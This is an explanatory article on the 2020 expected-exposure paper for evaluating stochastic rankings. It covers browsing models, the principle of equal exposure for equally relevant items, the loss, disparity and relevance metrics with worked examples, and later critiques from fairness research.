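# Expected exposure in stochastic rankings: the 2020 paper by Fernando Diaz and coauthors

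## How ranked lists divide attention, and what the 2020 paper set out to change

Expected exposure is the average amount of attention an item in a list of search results or recommendations gets when a system answers the same query many times. The concept comes from *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), by Diaz, Mitra and three colleagues, who proposed that equally relevant items should get equal attention on average. A system that always returns the same list cannot achieve this, because it always puts one of two equally relevant items above the other, and people look more at the higher one. Diaz and his colleagues therefore wanted evaluation to cover systems that draw the order of their results at random, so that the same query may return a different list each time.

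The paper belongs to information retrieval, the branch of computer science that deals with finding documents, products, songs or people in large collections. It also draws on research into the fairness of algorithms.

### Who gets looked at

People mostly read a list of results from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell undergraduates who were using Google to answer ten questions (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). In the 29 usable recordings from the first phase, the students looked at the first two results most, and about equally often. They looked at later results less, with a further drop around the sixth or seventh, where they had to scroll to see more.

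The students viewed the first two results almost equally but clicked the first far more often. In a second phase, the researchers secretly reversed Google's order for some participants, who then looked further down the list and clicked lower results. The average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. The students therefore responded to relevance, but they also favoured highly placed links over better ones they had seen further down, which the researchers called trust bias. Only five people saw the reversed lists, so this is weak evidence for the size of any effect.

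The study was small, but later research supports the general pattern. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) summarizes repeated findings that the top result gets most of the attention and that few users look past the six or seven results on the first desktop screen. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) found that online shoppers also worked down the list, though a discount tag or an unusual picture could draw their attention to an item out of order.

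A ranking therefore distributes attention as well as information. This can affect the income of the people behind the items. A driver on a ride-hailing platform, a host renting out a room or a musician on a streaming service earns little from a position in the ranking that nobody reaches.

### Why a perfect judge of relevance still has to break ties

An *information need* is what a person wants when sending a query or opening a page of recommendations. A *relevance grade* is the level of usefulness that an assessor assigns to an item for one information need, either yes/no or a point on a short scale. Because there are so few grades, many items share the same grade. Even a system with accurate grades for every item would have to put those items in some order, and the grades would provide no basis for choosing one.

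The order of documents with equal scores is often an accident of engineering. Lucene, an open-source search engine with many commercial users, by default orders them by an internal number that depends on when each document entered the index. In *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2018) built the index five times for each of several collections of news, tweets and web pages. Because several processes were adding documents at once, the internal numbers differed each time, and so did the rankings. The effect on standard measures of ranking quality was small, usually in the fourth decimal place. But these measures don't change when two equally relevant documents trade places, even though one author gains readers and the other loses them.

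The widely used evaluation program trec_eval sorts tied documents in reverse order of their identifiers. Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, considered this hard to defend as fair treatment of documents.

When scores are coarse, a tie-breaking rule can decide most of the list. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored Amazon beauty products by a few attributes, such as "fragrance-free", in 30,000 test lists that each contained one relevant product and 30 others. When ties were left in input order, which put the relevant product first, the system scored 0.85 on NDCG, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. It scored 0.17 when ties were broken by a scrambled code. Guo and colleagues chose attribute scores because they produce many ties. With a finer score, which produced exact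 ties in only 0.39% of lists, the tie-breaking rule barely changed the result. But finer scores also separate products that a human assessor would grade the same, and the differences between them may not matter to users.

### Two models of a person reading a list

Estimating how much attention a ranking gives an item requires a *browsing model*, a formula for how likely a user is to look at each position. An item's *exposure* is the attention the model predicts for it. Diaz and colleagues took two such models from existing measures of search quality. They count positions from 0, starting at the top.

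The simpler model comes from Moffat and Zobel's 2008 paper, *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*. The user always looks at the top item. After each item, the user continues to the next with a fixed probability γ, known as *patience*, and otherwise leaves. The chance of reaching position i, counting from 0, is therefore γ^i. With γ = 0.5, the value in the 2020 experiments, the chances for the first four positions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the user reaches the tenth result about once in 500 searches. The average number of items viewed is the sum of these chances over all positions, 1/(1 − γ), which is two for γ = 0.5 and five for γ = 0.8.

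The second model also lets the user stop because an item was good enough. It goes back to Chapelle, Metzler and colleagues (2009), in *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance*, who wanted a measure that gives less credit to documents shown below very relevant ones. Each item has a probability φ of satisfying the user and ending the search, normally zero if the item is irrelevant. In the version that Diaz and colleagues adopted, the user passes from one item to the next only if the item fails to satisfy and patience holds. The exposure at position i is then

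γ^i × (1 − φ₀)(1 − φ₁) … (1 − φᵢ₋₁),

where φ₀ is the stopping probability of the item at position 0, and so on. An item's exposure now depends on what stands above it. The table gives the weights for γ = 0.5, with a stopping probability of 0.5 for every relevant item.

| Position | Rank-biased precision | Expected reciprocal rank, all items relevant | Expected reciprocal rank, only the top item relevant |
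|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0156 | 0.0625 |

If a system always ranks item A first and an equally relevant item B second, the first model with γ = 0.5 gives A an exposure of 1 and B an exposure of 0.5. Over a thousand searches, A gets a thousand looks and B gets five hundred. Under the second model, with the stopping probability from the table, A gets four times as much exposure as B.

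A system that always returns the same ranking for the same query follows a *deterministic policy*. A *stochastic ranking policy* instead answers a query by drawing one ranking from a probability distribution over rankings. If the system tosses a fair coin to decide whether A or B goes first, each item has an exposure of 1 when it is first and 0.5 when it is second, which averages to 0.75. This average over all the rankings a policy may return for one query is the item's *expected exposure*. The two items' total exposure is 1.5 with or without the coin toss.

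How well the numbers describe real people depends on the model and its settings. A user with γ = 0.5 looks at the second result half as often as the first, whereas the students Joachims and colleagues watched looked at both about equally. A higher γ, which represents a more patient user, would make the gap between A and B smaller. Diaz and colleagues chose 0.5 to match standard practice at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems.

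Both models also assume a single list. Streaming services often show carousels, which are stacked rows of titles that people can swipe sideways. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed 2,375 such screens from a study with 87 participants. Attention declined down the page as usual, but the pattern from web search did not hold for sideways swiping. Diaz and colleagues had already noted that grids and other layouts would need their own browsing models. Their definition of expected exposure can use a different model, but someone has to supply one that fits the layout.

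### What existed before 2020

The traditional rule for ordering results, the probability ranking principle, is to list documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the rule is optimal under certain assumptions and fails without them. The main difficulty was that it treats each document separately, although a second report of the same event, for example, may be of little use to someone who has just read the first.

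Where the assumptions hold, a ranking can be scored by multiplying each item's probability of relevance by the attention its position gets, then adding up the products. As long as attention declines down the list, sorting by probability of relevance gives the highest possible total. Swapping two items with the same probability leaves the total unchanged, so the sorting rule allows either order and doesn't specify how to divide attention between them.

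Randomness entered the ranking of search results for a different purpose, which was to help new web pages get seen. Search engines ranked pages largely by popularity, and a page that nobody saw could not become popular, however good it was. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed setting aside a pool of pages, for instance those that no monitored user had yet visited, and mixing them into the results. The top few results could stay where they were. At each position below them, a biased coin decided whether the next page came from the shuffled pool or from the ordinary list. Too much mixing would displace good pages with untested ones, so they looked for the amount that gave users the best pages over the long run. In their analysis and simulations, a small amount worked best.

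They also ran a website of jokes for 45 days with 962 volunteers. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the group for which the site promoted new jokes than in the group that saw a strict popularity ranking. But the site put the new jokes just below twentieth place rather than at random places, so the trial is stronger evidence for promoting unknown pages than for randomizing their positions.

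In 2018 two papers turned to how rankings affect the items and the people behind them. One of them, *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* by Singh and Joachims, gives the example of six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. Under a standard formula in which attention falls with the logarithm of the rank, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which fits the absolute gap of 0.32; in relative terms the women get about 45% less.

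Their method lets the system's designer state a fairness condition, then computes the most useful probabilistic ranking that meets it. It uses linear programming to find the best table of probabilities that each item lands at each position, which avoids searching through every possible order. It then converts the table into a set of rankings to draw from. The conditions mostly concern groups, such as men and women, though a group may consist of one item.

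In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) argued that the attention each individual person or item receives should be proportional to its relevance. A single ranking is unlikely to achieve this, because how quickly attention falls down a page depends on human habits, not on how quickly relevance falls. They therefore added up attention and relevance over a series of rankings and asked that the ratio of the two totals be the same for every individual. Their method reorders the results of each new query to make up for earlier shortfalls, within a limit on how much quality the ranking may lose. Even when the limit allows no loss, the method can still reorder tied items.

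The series may contain many different queries, and Diaz and colleagues were concerned that a system could make up for an item's lack of attention on one query by raising it on another where it is less suitable. For example, a restaurant that was hard to find in searches for vegan food might be ranked higher in searches for steak. In the 2020 paper, they measure exposure separately for each information need, so extra attention on one query cannot offset too little on another.

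### The authors and their paper

Fernando Diaz, Bhaskar Mitra and Asia Biega were at Microsoft in Montréal when the paper appeared. Biega was also first author on *Equity of Attention*. Michael Ekstrand was at Boise State University and Ben Carterette at Spotify in New York. They published the paper in the proceedings of the 29th ACM International Conference on Information and Knowledge Management, held online in October 2020.

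Diaz and his coauthors list three contributions. They define expected exposure and ways to compute it, using browsing models already used to score rankings. They then relate it to existing measures of relevance, diversity and fairness. Finally, they apply it to randomized versions of existing search and recommendation systems, using archived entries to a TREC competition and a large set of film ratings. Stochastic rankers were rare outside specialized research on online learning, so they made their own by shuffling the output of ordinary rankers. They also trained a ranking model directly on the new measure.

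## The principle of equal expected exposure and the case for and against it

The principle is that a system should give the same expected exposure to all items with the same relevance grade for an information need, including irrelevant items. If a hundred documents are equally useless for a query, the system should not always rank the same one above the rest.

The principle alone would permit some very bad search engines. A system that shuffled its whole collection for every query would satisfy it, because every item would have the same expected exposure. Diaz and colleagues therefore combine the principle with the older rule that more relevant items come first. An ideal system ranks items by relevance grade and shuffles the items within each grade. With three relevant documents and two irrelevant ones, there are 3! × 2! = 12 such orders, and the ideal system picks one at random each time.

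### The argument for equal exposure

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People look more at higher positions.
2. Attention benefits the people who produce the items, and it shapes what users learn and choose.
3. If two items are equally relevant, there is no good reason to give one of them more attention.
4. A fixed order always gives one of them more attention.
5. The system should therefore vary the order.

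The claim about fixed orders follows from the browsing models, which give each position a different weight. It would fail only for positions that users look at equally, as the students in the eye-tracking study looked at the first two results.

The claim that equal relevance gives no reason for unequal attention is a moral judgment. Biega and colleagues had earlier used theories of distributive justice to support a similar idea. They treated searchers' attention as a resource to distribute, and relevance as a proxy for how much of it a person or item deserves.

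Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, question whether relevance can measure how much exposure an item deserves. Researchers developed relevance scores to measure usefulness to the searcher, and a job seeker's usefulness to an employer may not match the exposure they deserve. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that scores used to allocate exposure should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable and available. In their simulations, scores inferred from clicks were neither reliably available nor comparable. Clicks reveal little about items that nobody saw, and the scores did not accurately show how much more relevant one item was than another. The 2020 principle is less vulnerable to the lack of comparability because it uses only the order of the grades, but it depends heavily on the grades correctly identifying which items are tied.

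One argument for the principle is that sharing attention among documents with the same relevance grade doesn't make the results worse for users, as far as the grades can measure. Users do lose a little if one of two tied documents is better but the grading scale is too coarse to distinguish them.

### Reasons beyond fairness to producers

Diaz and colleagues also expect benefits for users and platforms. Lawyers looking for evidence and researchers reviewing a literature might be less likely to miss an important document. People with minority interests might be better served if the system did not always favour the majority's preferences. Varying the rankings might weaken the feedback that makes popular items more popular, and might give users a more accurate picture of who produces relevant work. It might also help platforms retain users, as well as producers, such as ride-hailing drivers,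 who would otherwise get too little business.

They argue for these effects, in part by citing other research, but do not test them. Their experiments examine whether the new measure distinguishes two methods of randomization, whether it captures something that a measure of a single ranking misses, and whether a model can be trained to score well on it. They say the effect of randomization on user satisfaction is still being researched.

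Some of the benefits are less certain than they appear. Under the simpler browsing model, a lawyer who searches once will on average see the same number of relevant documents whether or not the system shuffles them, though shuffling changes which ones the lawyer misses. Shuffling helps when the lawyer repeats the search, or when several people search and compare results, because a document missed in one search may turn up in another.

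A different difficulty arises when a minority of users prefers a different result. Suppose that 80% of users prefer result A, 20% prefer result B, and both results have the same relevance grade. A fixed order with A on top puts the preferred result first for 80% of users. A coin toss does so for only 50% on average, but it gives both groups the same chance of seeing their preferred result first. Whether the coin toss would lead more people to stay with the service is an empirical question.

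### How it differs from related ideas of fairness

Proportional exposure gives an item that is twice as relevant twice the exposure. Like the 2020 principle, it gives tied items equal exposure, but it treats unequal items differently and may be impossible to satisfy with a single list. For two items with relevance 0.8 and 0.2, and γ = 0.5, the total exposure is 1.5, so proportional shares would be 1.2 and 0.3, but no item can get more than 1. Singh and Joachims's *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) handles such cases with a one-sided rule that only stops items of higher merit from getting more than their proportional share. Merit there can be any suitable function of relevance. If the two items have different grades, their 2020 targets are 1 and 0.5, which a fixed order achieves.

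**Equity of attention.** Biega and colleagues apply proportionality to totals over many queries. Diaz and colleagues judge each query separately, so that too little exposure on one query can't be offset by extra exposure on another. They compare the two approaches to averaging per-query scores and computing one score from pooled data. The organizers of a shared test of fair ranking systems measured exposure both ways. According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), they gave participants several copies of each query and let them submit a different ranking for each copy.

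*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to measure exposure separately for each query, because attention is not always welcome. One dentist might get most of her attention from searches for good dentists, and another from searches for dentists to avoid. If their totals matched, a measure based on totals would make the system look fairer than it is. If the two dentists were equally relevant to both queries, the 2020 principle would require equal exposure on each. In practice, though, the averages don't mean much until a system has handled repeated searches for the same thing.

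Meritocratic fairness, an idea from research on algorithms that learn to choose among candidates, requires that a less qualified candidate never have a better chance than a more qualified one. A ranking sorted by relevance meets that condition, even if it always puts the same one of two equal candidates first. The ideal system of Diaz and colleagues meets it too, but must also give equal candidates equal expected exposure. They expect this to prevent runaway popularity, which meritocratic fairness allows.

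**Individual fairness.** In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. If two people are close by a chosen measure of similarity, their probabilities of each outcome should also be close. Diaz and colleagues apply this to ranking. They count two documents as similar when they share a relevance grade, and they treat expected exposure as the outcome. A system that reaches the target exposure is individually fair by this definition.

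Diaz and his coauthors acknowledge that a fair system and an unfair one can have similar scores on their measure, a loss that sums the squared differences between each item's exposure and its target. Suppose four tied documents each have a target of 0.47. If all four fall short by 0.1, they add 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to the loss. If three reach the target and the fourth falls short by 0.2, they also add 0.04. Only the first system treats the four documents alike, but the total loss is nearly the same for both if the missing exposure is spread thinly over many irrelevant documents.

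### Two items that are almost tied

Under this principle, an item's fair share of attention depends on how finely relevance is graded. Suppose two job applicants have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and γ = 0.5. If the scores count as separate grades, the ideal system always puts the 0.80 applicant first, and the target exposures are 1 and 0.5. If an assessor rounds both scores to 0.8, the applicants share a grade and each has a target of 0.75.

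The target depends only on the order of the grades, not on the size of the gaps between them, so applicants with scores of 0.80 and 0.10 would also have targets of 1 and 0.5. If no two items share a grade, there is only one ideal order, and a system that always returns it has zero loss.

This fits poorly with Diaz and colleagues' opening concern that rankings can turn a small difference in relevance into a large difference in what producers earn. Their principle prevents this only when the two items receive the same grade. Proportional exposure would give the two applicants in the example nearly equal exposure, about 0.755 and 0.745.

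The effect is larger in Singh and Joachims's example of six software applicants, where the three men score slightly higher than the three women. With γ = 0.5, if each score is treated as a separate grade, the average target exposure is 0.58 for the men and 0.07 for the women. If all six applicants share a grade, each has a target of 0.33.

The collections in the 2020 experiments have either yes/no judgments or five grades, so there are plenty of ties to which the principle applies. But fine-grained scores from a computer rarely tie exactly, as Guo and colleagues found. The principle doesn't specify how close two items must be to count as equal, so anyone applying it to such scores has to decide.

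### Impact instead of exposure

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, criticize exposure-based fairness rules in general. They note that nobody has justified any particular formula for turning merit into exposure. Most earlier work made exposure proportional to relevance, but it could equally have used relevance squared.

The 2020 principle needs no such formula for tied items, but its exposure target for items in different grades depends on the browsing model. With one item in each grade, an item gets twice the exposure of the next one down if γ = 0.5, but only 1.25 times as much if γ = 0.8. The ratio depends on users' patience, not on the merit of the items.

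They also argue that producers care about exposure mainly for its impact, meaning what it brings them, such as clicks, bookings or revenue. A hiring site could give men and women equal exposure overall while showing the men for well-paid jobs and the women for badly paid ones. Judging each query separately would reveal this if the men and women had the same relevance grades for the well-paid jobs.

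Their main example has two users and two items, A and B. For the first user, A has relevance 0.8 and B 0.3. For the second, A has 0.5 and B 0.4. Each user sees only the top position. The impact on an item is its exposure to each user multiplied by its relevance to that user, summed over both users.

A's relevance adds up to 1.3 and B's to 0.7, so proportional exposure gives A 1.3 of the two available looks and B 0.7. The arrangement that serves users best takes all of B's looks from the second user, who loses least by it, so the impact on B is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the system shuffled the items at random for both users, B would get half of each user's attention. Its impact would then be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35, which is higher than under the rule meant to protect it.

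Saito and Joachims instead propose two conditions. The first, envy-freeness, is that no item should be able to gain by swapping its positions for another item's. The second is that no item should do worse than under uniform shuffling. Proportional exposure fails both in this example. It fails the first because B's impact would rise from 0.28 to 0.42 if it had A's positions. Saito and Joachims's method maximizes the product of all the impacts, which economists call Nash social welfare. The product is zero if any item gets nothing, so the method avoids leaving any item out. In the example, it shows A to the first user and B to the second.

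Their proportional target adds up exposure across users, whereas the 2020 principle treats each user's page as a separate information need. The last two rows of the table show the result of applying the 2020 principle to the example. Neither paper includes this calculation.

| Policy | Exposure of B | Impact on A | Impact on B | Total relevance seen by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
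| Proportional exposure | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Uniform shuffling | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2020 principle, all grades different | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 2020 principle, 0.5 and 0.4 share a grade | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

If all the grades differ, equal expected exposure gives the same result as sorting, and B gets nothing. If 0.5 and 0.4 count as a tie, the system tosses a coin for the second user, and the impact on B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is still less than under proportional exposure.

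Whether this is an objection depends on what B is owed. Under the Nash policy, the second user always sees B, even though A is more relevant to that user. Someone who thinks that users should see the more relevant item will accept that B gets no exposure. Saito and Joachims think that a system harms an item by leaving it worse off than random shuffling would, and that the item's producer is then likely to leave the platform. The two approaches are closer for items that are equally relevant to every user, because envy-freeness then also requires equal total impact.

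They also ran simulations with 100 users and 50 items. When popularity was most uneven, proportional exposure left 40% of the items with an impact more than 10% below what shuffling would have given them. Sorting by relevance did this to 80% of the items. The Nash policy avoided such losses but made the rankings less useful to users, increasingly so as popularity became more uneven.

A defender of the 2020 paper can reply that its method allows other targets. Diaz and colleagues suggest choosing a different one if, for example, authors from underrepresented groups tend to get lower grades, and they sketch targets for whole groups. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) likewise treats equal expected exposure as one example of a principle that could set the target. Even the Nash policy could serve as a target, with exposures of 1 and 0 for the first user and 0 and 1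 for the second. But a defender who replies this way is defending the method of measurement, and concedes that equal exposure for tied items may not be the right standard everywhere. Singh and Joachims had already suspected that this was true of any single definition of fair ranking.

### Producers with different needs and incomes

Two papers from 2026 challenge the link between attention and benefit. In one, *Equity vs. Equality*, Tu, Su and colleagues argue that equal exposure is worth more to some producers than to others. A new brand may mainly want to be seen, while an established one wants sales. They give each producer its own value for a view and for a sale, and ask that producers' gains be proportional to what each expects.

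Tu and colleagues had no data on what real producers want, so they drew the values at random, typically around 10 for a view and 100 for a sale. In these simulations, the better version of their algorithm matched the mix of views and sales to producers' preferences more closely than its competitors did. Its correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 on four datasets, while the competitors reached 0.32 at most. This shows that a system can serve different needs once it knows them. The method does not specify who sets the expectations. Tu and colleagues suggest negotiation between platform and producers, in which merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect more in return. Two equally relevant items might then get different amounts of attention because one producer paid more.

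Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, point out that the value of exposure can depend on when and where it occurs. A news story gains most from early readers, and a restaurant from nearby customers at mealtimes. They propose making total income over time proportional to relevance.

Random ordering deals with part of this problem. If a system orders two tied restaurants at random, anew for each search, they will share both the lunchtime and the midnight searches about equally in the long run. The objection is stronger against systems that make up for lost exposure later, when it may be worth less. It also applies when one item earns more per view than another at the same moment.

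In that situation, equal income and equal exposure conflict. Suppose two equally relevant items earn 2 and 1 per view, and γ = 0.5. Equal income requires exposures of 0.5 and 1, respectively, so the system would always have to put the lower-earning item first. The 2020 principle was meant to rule out such a fixed order of tied items.

The evidence does not yet show how often this matters. Li and colleagues took income patterns from the logs of 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 shop products and applied them to unrelated documents in standard search collections. Their algorithm came closest to fair incomes, but it was given the income per look in advance. They also adapted the competing fairness methods to aim for fair incomes, so the comparison does not show how unequal incomes would be on a real platform that equalized exposure.

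## Measuring the distance from equal exposure

Diaz and colleagues score a system by how far each item's expected exposure is from its *target exposure*, ε*, the expected exposure the item would get from the ideal system.

### The target

If m items are relevant, the ideal system puts them in the top m positions in random order, so each of them appears equally often at each of those positions. Under the simpler browsing model, the exposures of the top m positions add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1), which equals (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ). Each relevant item gets an equal share:

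ε* = (1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, a single relevant item has a target of 1, two have 0.75 each, and ten have about 0.2 each.

When there are more than two grades, the items of each grade take the positions directly below all the better ones. If b items have a higher grade and k items share the grade in question, each of those k items has the target

ε* = γ^b (1 − γ^k) / (k(1 − γ)).

With one excellent document and two good ones, the targets are 1 for the excellent document and (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375 for each good one. In a large collection, the same formula gives each irrelevant item a target close to zero, because so many of them share the little remaining attention.

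In the other browsing model, a relevant item may satisfy the user and end the search. The target for yes/no grades has the same form under this model, with γ(1 − φ) in place of γ. If there are two relevant items and γ and φ are both 0.5, each item has a target of 0.625.

### Disparity and exposure relevance

Multiplying out the squares in the *expected exposure loss* (EE-L) gives three terms, each added up over all items:

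EE-L = Σ(ε − ε*)² = Σε² − 2Σεε* + Σε*².

The first term, Σε², is the *disparity* (EE-D), which does not depend on relevance. The browsing model fixes the total exposure, so the sum of squares is lowest when every item gets the same amount and highest when the order never changes. The subtracted term, 2Σεε*, is the *exposure relevance* (EE-R), which is high when exposure goes to items with high target exposure. The last term depends only on the targets, so it is the same for every system that answers the query.

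With four items, two of them relevant, and γ = 0.5, each relevant item has a target of 0.75 and each irrelevant one 0.1875, so the constant term is 1.195.

| System | EE-D | EE-R | EE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal shuffle | 1.195 | 2.391 | 0 |
| Fixed order, relevant items first | 1.328 | 2.391 | 0.133 |
| Uniform shuffle of all four items | 0.879 | 1.758 | 0.316 |
| Fixed order, relevant items last | 1.328 | 1.125 | 1.398 |

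The two fixed orders, one the most useful possible and the other the least, have the same disparity. The correct fixed order has the same exposure relevance as the ideal shuffle, so only its higher disparity distinguishes it.

The uniform shuffle has a larger loss (0.316) than the correct fixed order (0.133), even though only the shuffle treats equally relevant items equally. The loss includes both unequal treatment of items within a grade, which accounts for all of the fixed order's loss, and too much or too little attention to a whole grade, which accounts for all of the shuffle's.

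In a large collection, a random shuffle can instead have a lower loss than a perfect fixed ranking. Suppose that ten documents are relevant among millions, again with γ = 0.5. A fixed order with all ten at the top has a disparity of 1.333, an exposure relevance of 0.798 and a constant term of 0.399, so its loss is 0.934. Shuffling the whole collection gives every document almost no exposure, so disparity and exposure relevance are both close to zero and the loss is 0.399, even though the user almost never sees anything relevant. With this γ, the shuffle has the lower loss whenever six or more documents are relevant. Anyone who looks only at the total loss could therefore prefer a useless system to a good one that never varies its order.

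### Comparing systems over a range of randomness

Diaz and his coauthors mostly compare systems by the area under a curve instead of by the total loss. Many stochastic rankers have a setting that controls how random they are, from always returning the original list to shuffling it completely. The curve plots exposure relevance against disparity as this setting changes, and the area under it is the *EE-AUC*. In the paper's plots, the complete shuffle lies at zero on both axes and the original list at a disparity of 1.

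A ranker has a large area if it keeps attention on relevant items while spreading it more evenly among them. In the four-item example, shuffling only within grades lowers disparity from 1.328 to 1.195 without lowering exposure relevance. Swapping items at random would lower both.

The curve avoids the problem with the total loss because it compares the relevance of systems at equal disparity. But it describes a ranker together with a method of randomizing it, at every level of randomization from none to complete. A company has to run its system at one level, and the ranker with the larger area under its curve may not be the better one at that level.

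### Adding up exposure by group

Diaz and colleagues measure fairness to groups, such as men and women or large and small publishers, by adding up the exposure of each group's items and comparing each total with a target. The target can be the same for every group, or proportional to the group's share of the population or to the relevance of its items. The squared difference between the totals and their targets splits into disparity and relevance, as before.

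Group totals can hide unequal treatment of individual items. In the four-item example, suppose that both relevant items belong to one group and both irrelevant items to another, and that each group's target is the sum of its items' targets. The correct fixed order gives the groups exposures of 1.5 and 0.375, equal to their targets, even though one relevant item always gets twice the exposure of the other.

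If the groups are subtopics of a query instead of kinds of producers, the relevance part of the group measure is proportional to an existing measure of topical diversity, provided each subtopic is weighted by its share of the relevant documents. Diaz and colleagues think the disparity part serves the same purpose as a separate term that diversity measures often include to ensure no subtopic is left out.

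*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared test of academic search systems that used the group version in 2020. The organizers took 200 test queries from the logs of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and repeated each one 100 times, so that a system could return up to 100 different rankings. They estimated relevance from clicks. Assessors recorded the country where each author worked, and the organizers divided authors into advanced and developing economies. Participants did not know this division when they built their systems.

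The score was the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the two groups' exposures and their targets, so it is not on the same scale as EE-L. Six teams submitted 28 runs, 23 of them for the task of reordering a given set of papers. Scores on that task ranged from 0.428 (the best) to 1.067. One team, NLE, took the first five places with a method that randomized its rankings. Its results were fairly relevant, but its lead came more from low disparity.

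The top runs all varied their rankings, which fits the argument for randomization. But they also all used outside resources, such as word representations trained on other text, so the test did not isolate the effect of randomization. The data were also incomplete, because the assessors could establish countries for only 2,008 of the 4,693 candidate papers.

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) compare measures of fairness to groups by writing them in a common notation. Ekstrand also coauthored the 2020 paper on expected exposure. They find that most of the measures are based on exposure weighted by position. The measures differ mainly in how they relate exposure to relevance and how they combine the results. EE-L, for example, penalizes too much exposure for a disadvantaged group as heavily as too little.

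Missing relevance judgments affect EE-L and EE-R much as they affect ordinary measures of ranking quality. The usual remedy treats unjudged items as irrelevant, which Raj and Ekstrand call straightforward but biased. With expected exposure, the bias also affects items that assessors did judge. If four documents are relevant and γ = 0.5, each has a target exposure of 0.47. If assessors have found only two of them, each of those two has a target of 0.75, and a system that shares attention among all four looks unfair.

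Their notation also changes the measure by averaging exposure over all queries before comparing it with the target. This again lets too much exposure on one query offset too little on another, which the 2020 paper set out to prevent.

### Who misses out

The loss also doesn't show which users see which items. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, by Diaz, Mitra and others, starts from this problem. Its example is a website that shows one job at a time to two men and two women. There are four jobs, two well paid and two badly paid, and all four suit everyone, so the ideal system shows each person each job a quarter of the time.

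Suppose one system shows each person one well-paid job and one badly paid job, alternating between them. Another system alternates between the two well-paid jobs for men and the two badly paid jobs for women. In both systems, every person sees each job either half the time or never, so every exposure misses its target by 0.25. The average squared difference is therefore 0.0625 for both, although only the second system steers women toward badly paid work.

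The paper defines six measures to tell such systems apart. Each considers items either individually or in groups, and users either individually, in groups or all together. The measure for individual users and individual items, called II-F, is the 2020 loss divided by the number of items and averaged over users. A system with a perfect II-F score is also perfect on the other five, because there are no deviations to add up. When the II-F score is not perfect, the measures can differ. In the job example, the measure for groups of users and groups of items is zero for the first system and 0.0625 for the second.

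They also diverged on real data. The experiments ran each of 15 film recommenders at seven levels of randomness. II-F's ranking of the resulting systems usually had little in common with the other measures' rankings. In a separate comparison of five recommenders by the area under the curve, SLIM came first on II-F and last on four of the other five measures.

### Does the recommender version measure fairness?

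The most serious empirical criticism concerns II-F. In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) tested measures that combine fairness to individual items with relevance on four datasets, covering music, beauty products, videos and films. On each dataset they ran four recommenders with and without a reranker that promoted items few people had been shown, for a total of eight systems per dataset.

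II-F ranked the systems much as ordinary relevance measures did. It agreed far less with measures of fairness alone, and on the music and video data it tended to reverse the order those measures gave. The best possible II-F score is 0 and the worst is nominally 1. On the beauty products, all eight systems scored 0.006, so they all looked almost perfectly fair.

In a further test, Rampisela and her coauthors built artificial recommendations for 1,000 users from a catalogue of 10,000 items. They first gave every user the same ten items, which were irrelevant to nearly all of them, and then replaced these step by step until each user had ten relevant items of their own. Measures of relevance and of fairness went from about their worst values to their best. II-F also improved, but stayed between 0 and 0.0015.

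The scores are so small in large part because they are divided by the number of items, nearly all of which are irrelevant to any one user and get no exposure. The original loss is a sum and has no such division. With γ = 0.8, the value in these tests, and lists of ten, the sum cannot exceed about 5 for any user with yes/no grades. Dividing by the 791 beauty products makes the worst possible II-F about 0.0063. A score of 0.006 was therefore close to the worst possible, though it looks nearly perfect. In the artificial test, the original sum would have shown a clear drop, from about 4.7 to about 0.75.

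The division doesn't affect how II-F orders systems on the same dataset, so the 2020 loss, averaged over users, would have ranked them identically. But the division makes the published numbers easy to misread. The paper that introduced II-F for recommenders rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1 across the systems it tested. Rescaling makes differences between systems visible but doesn't show whether even the best one is good.

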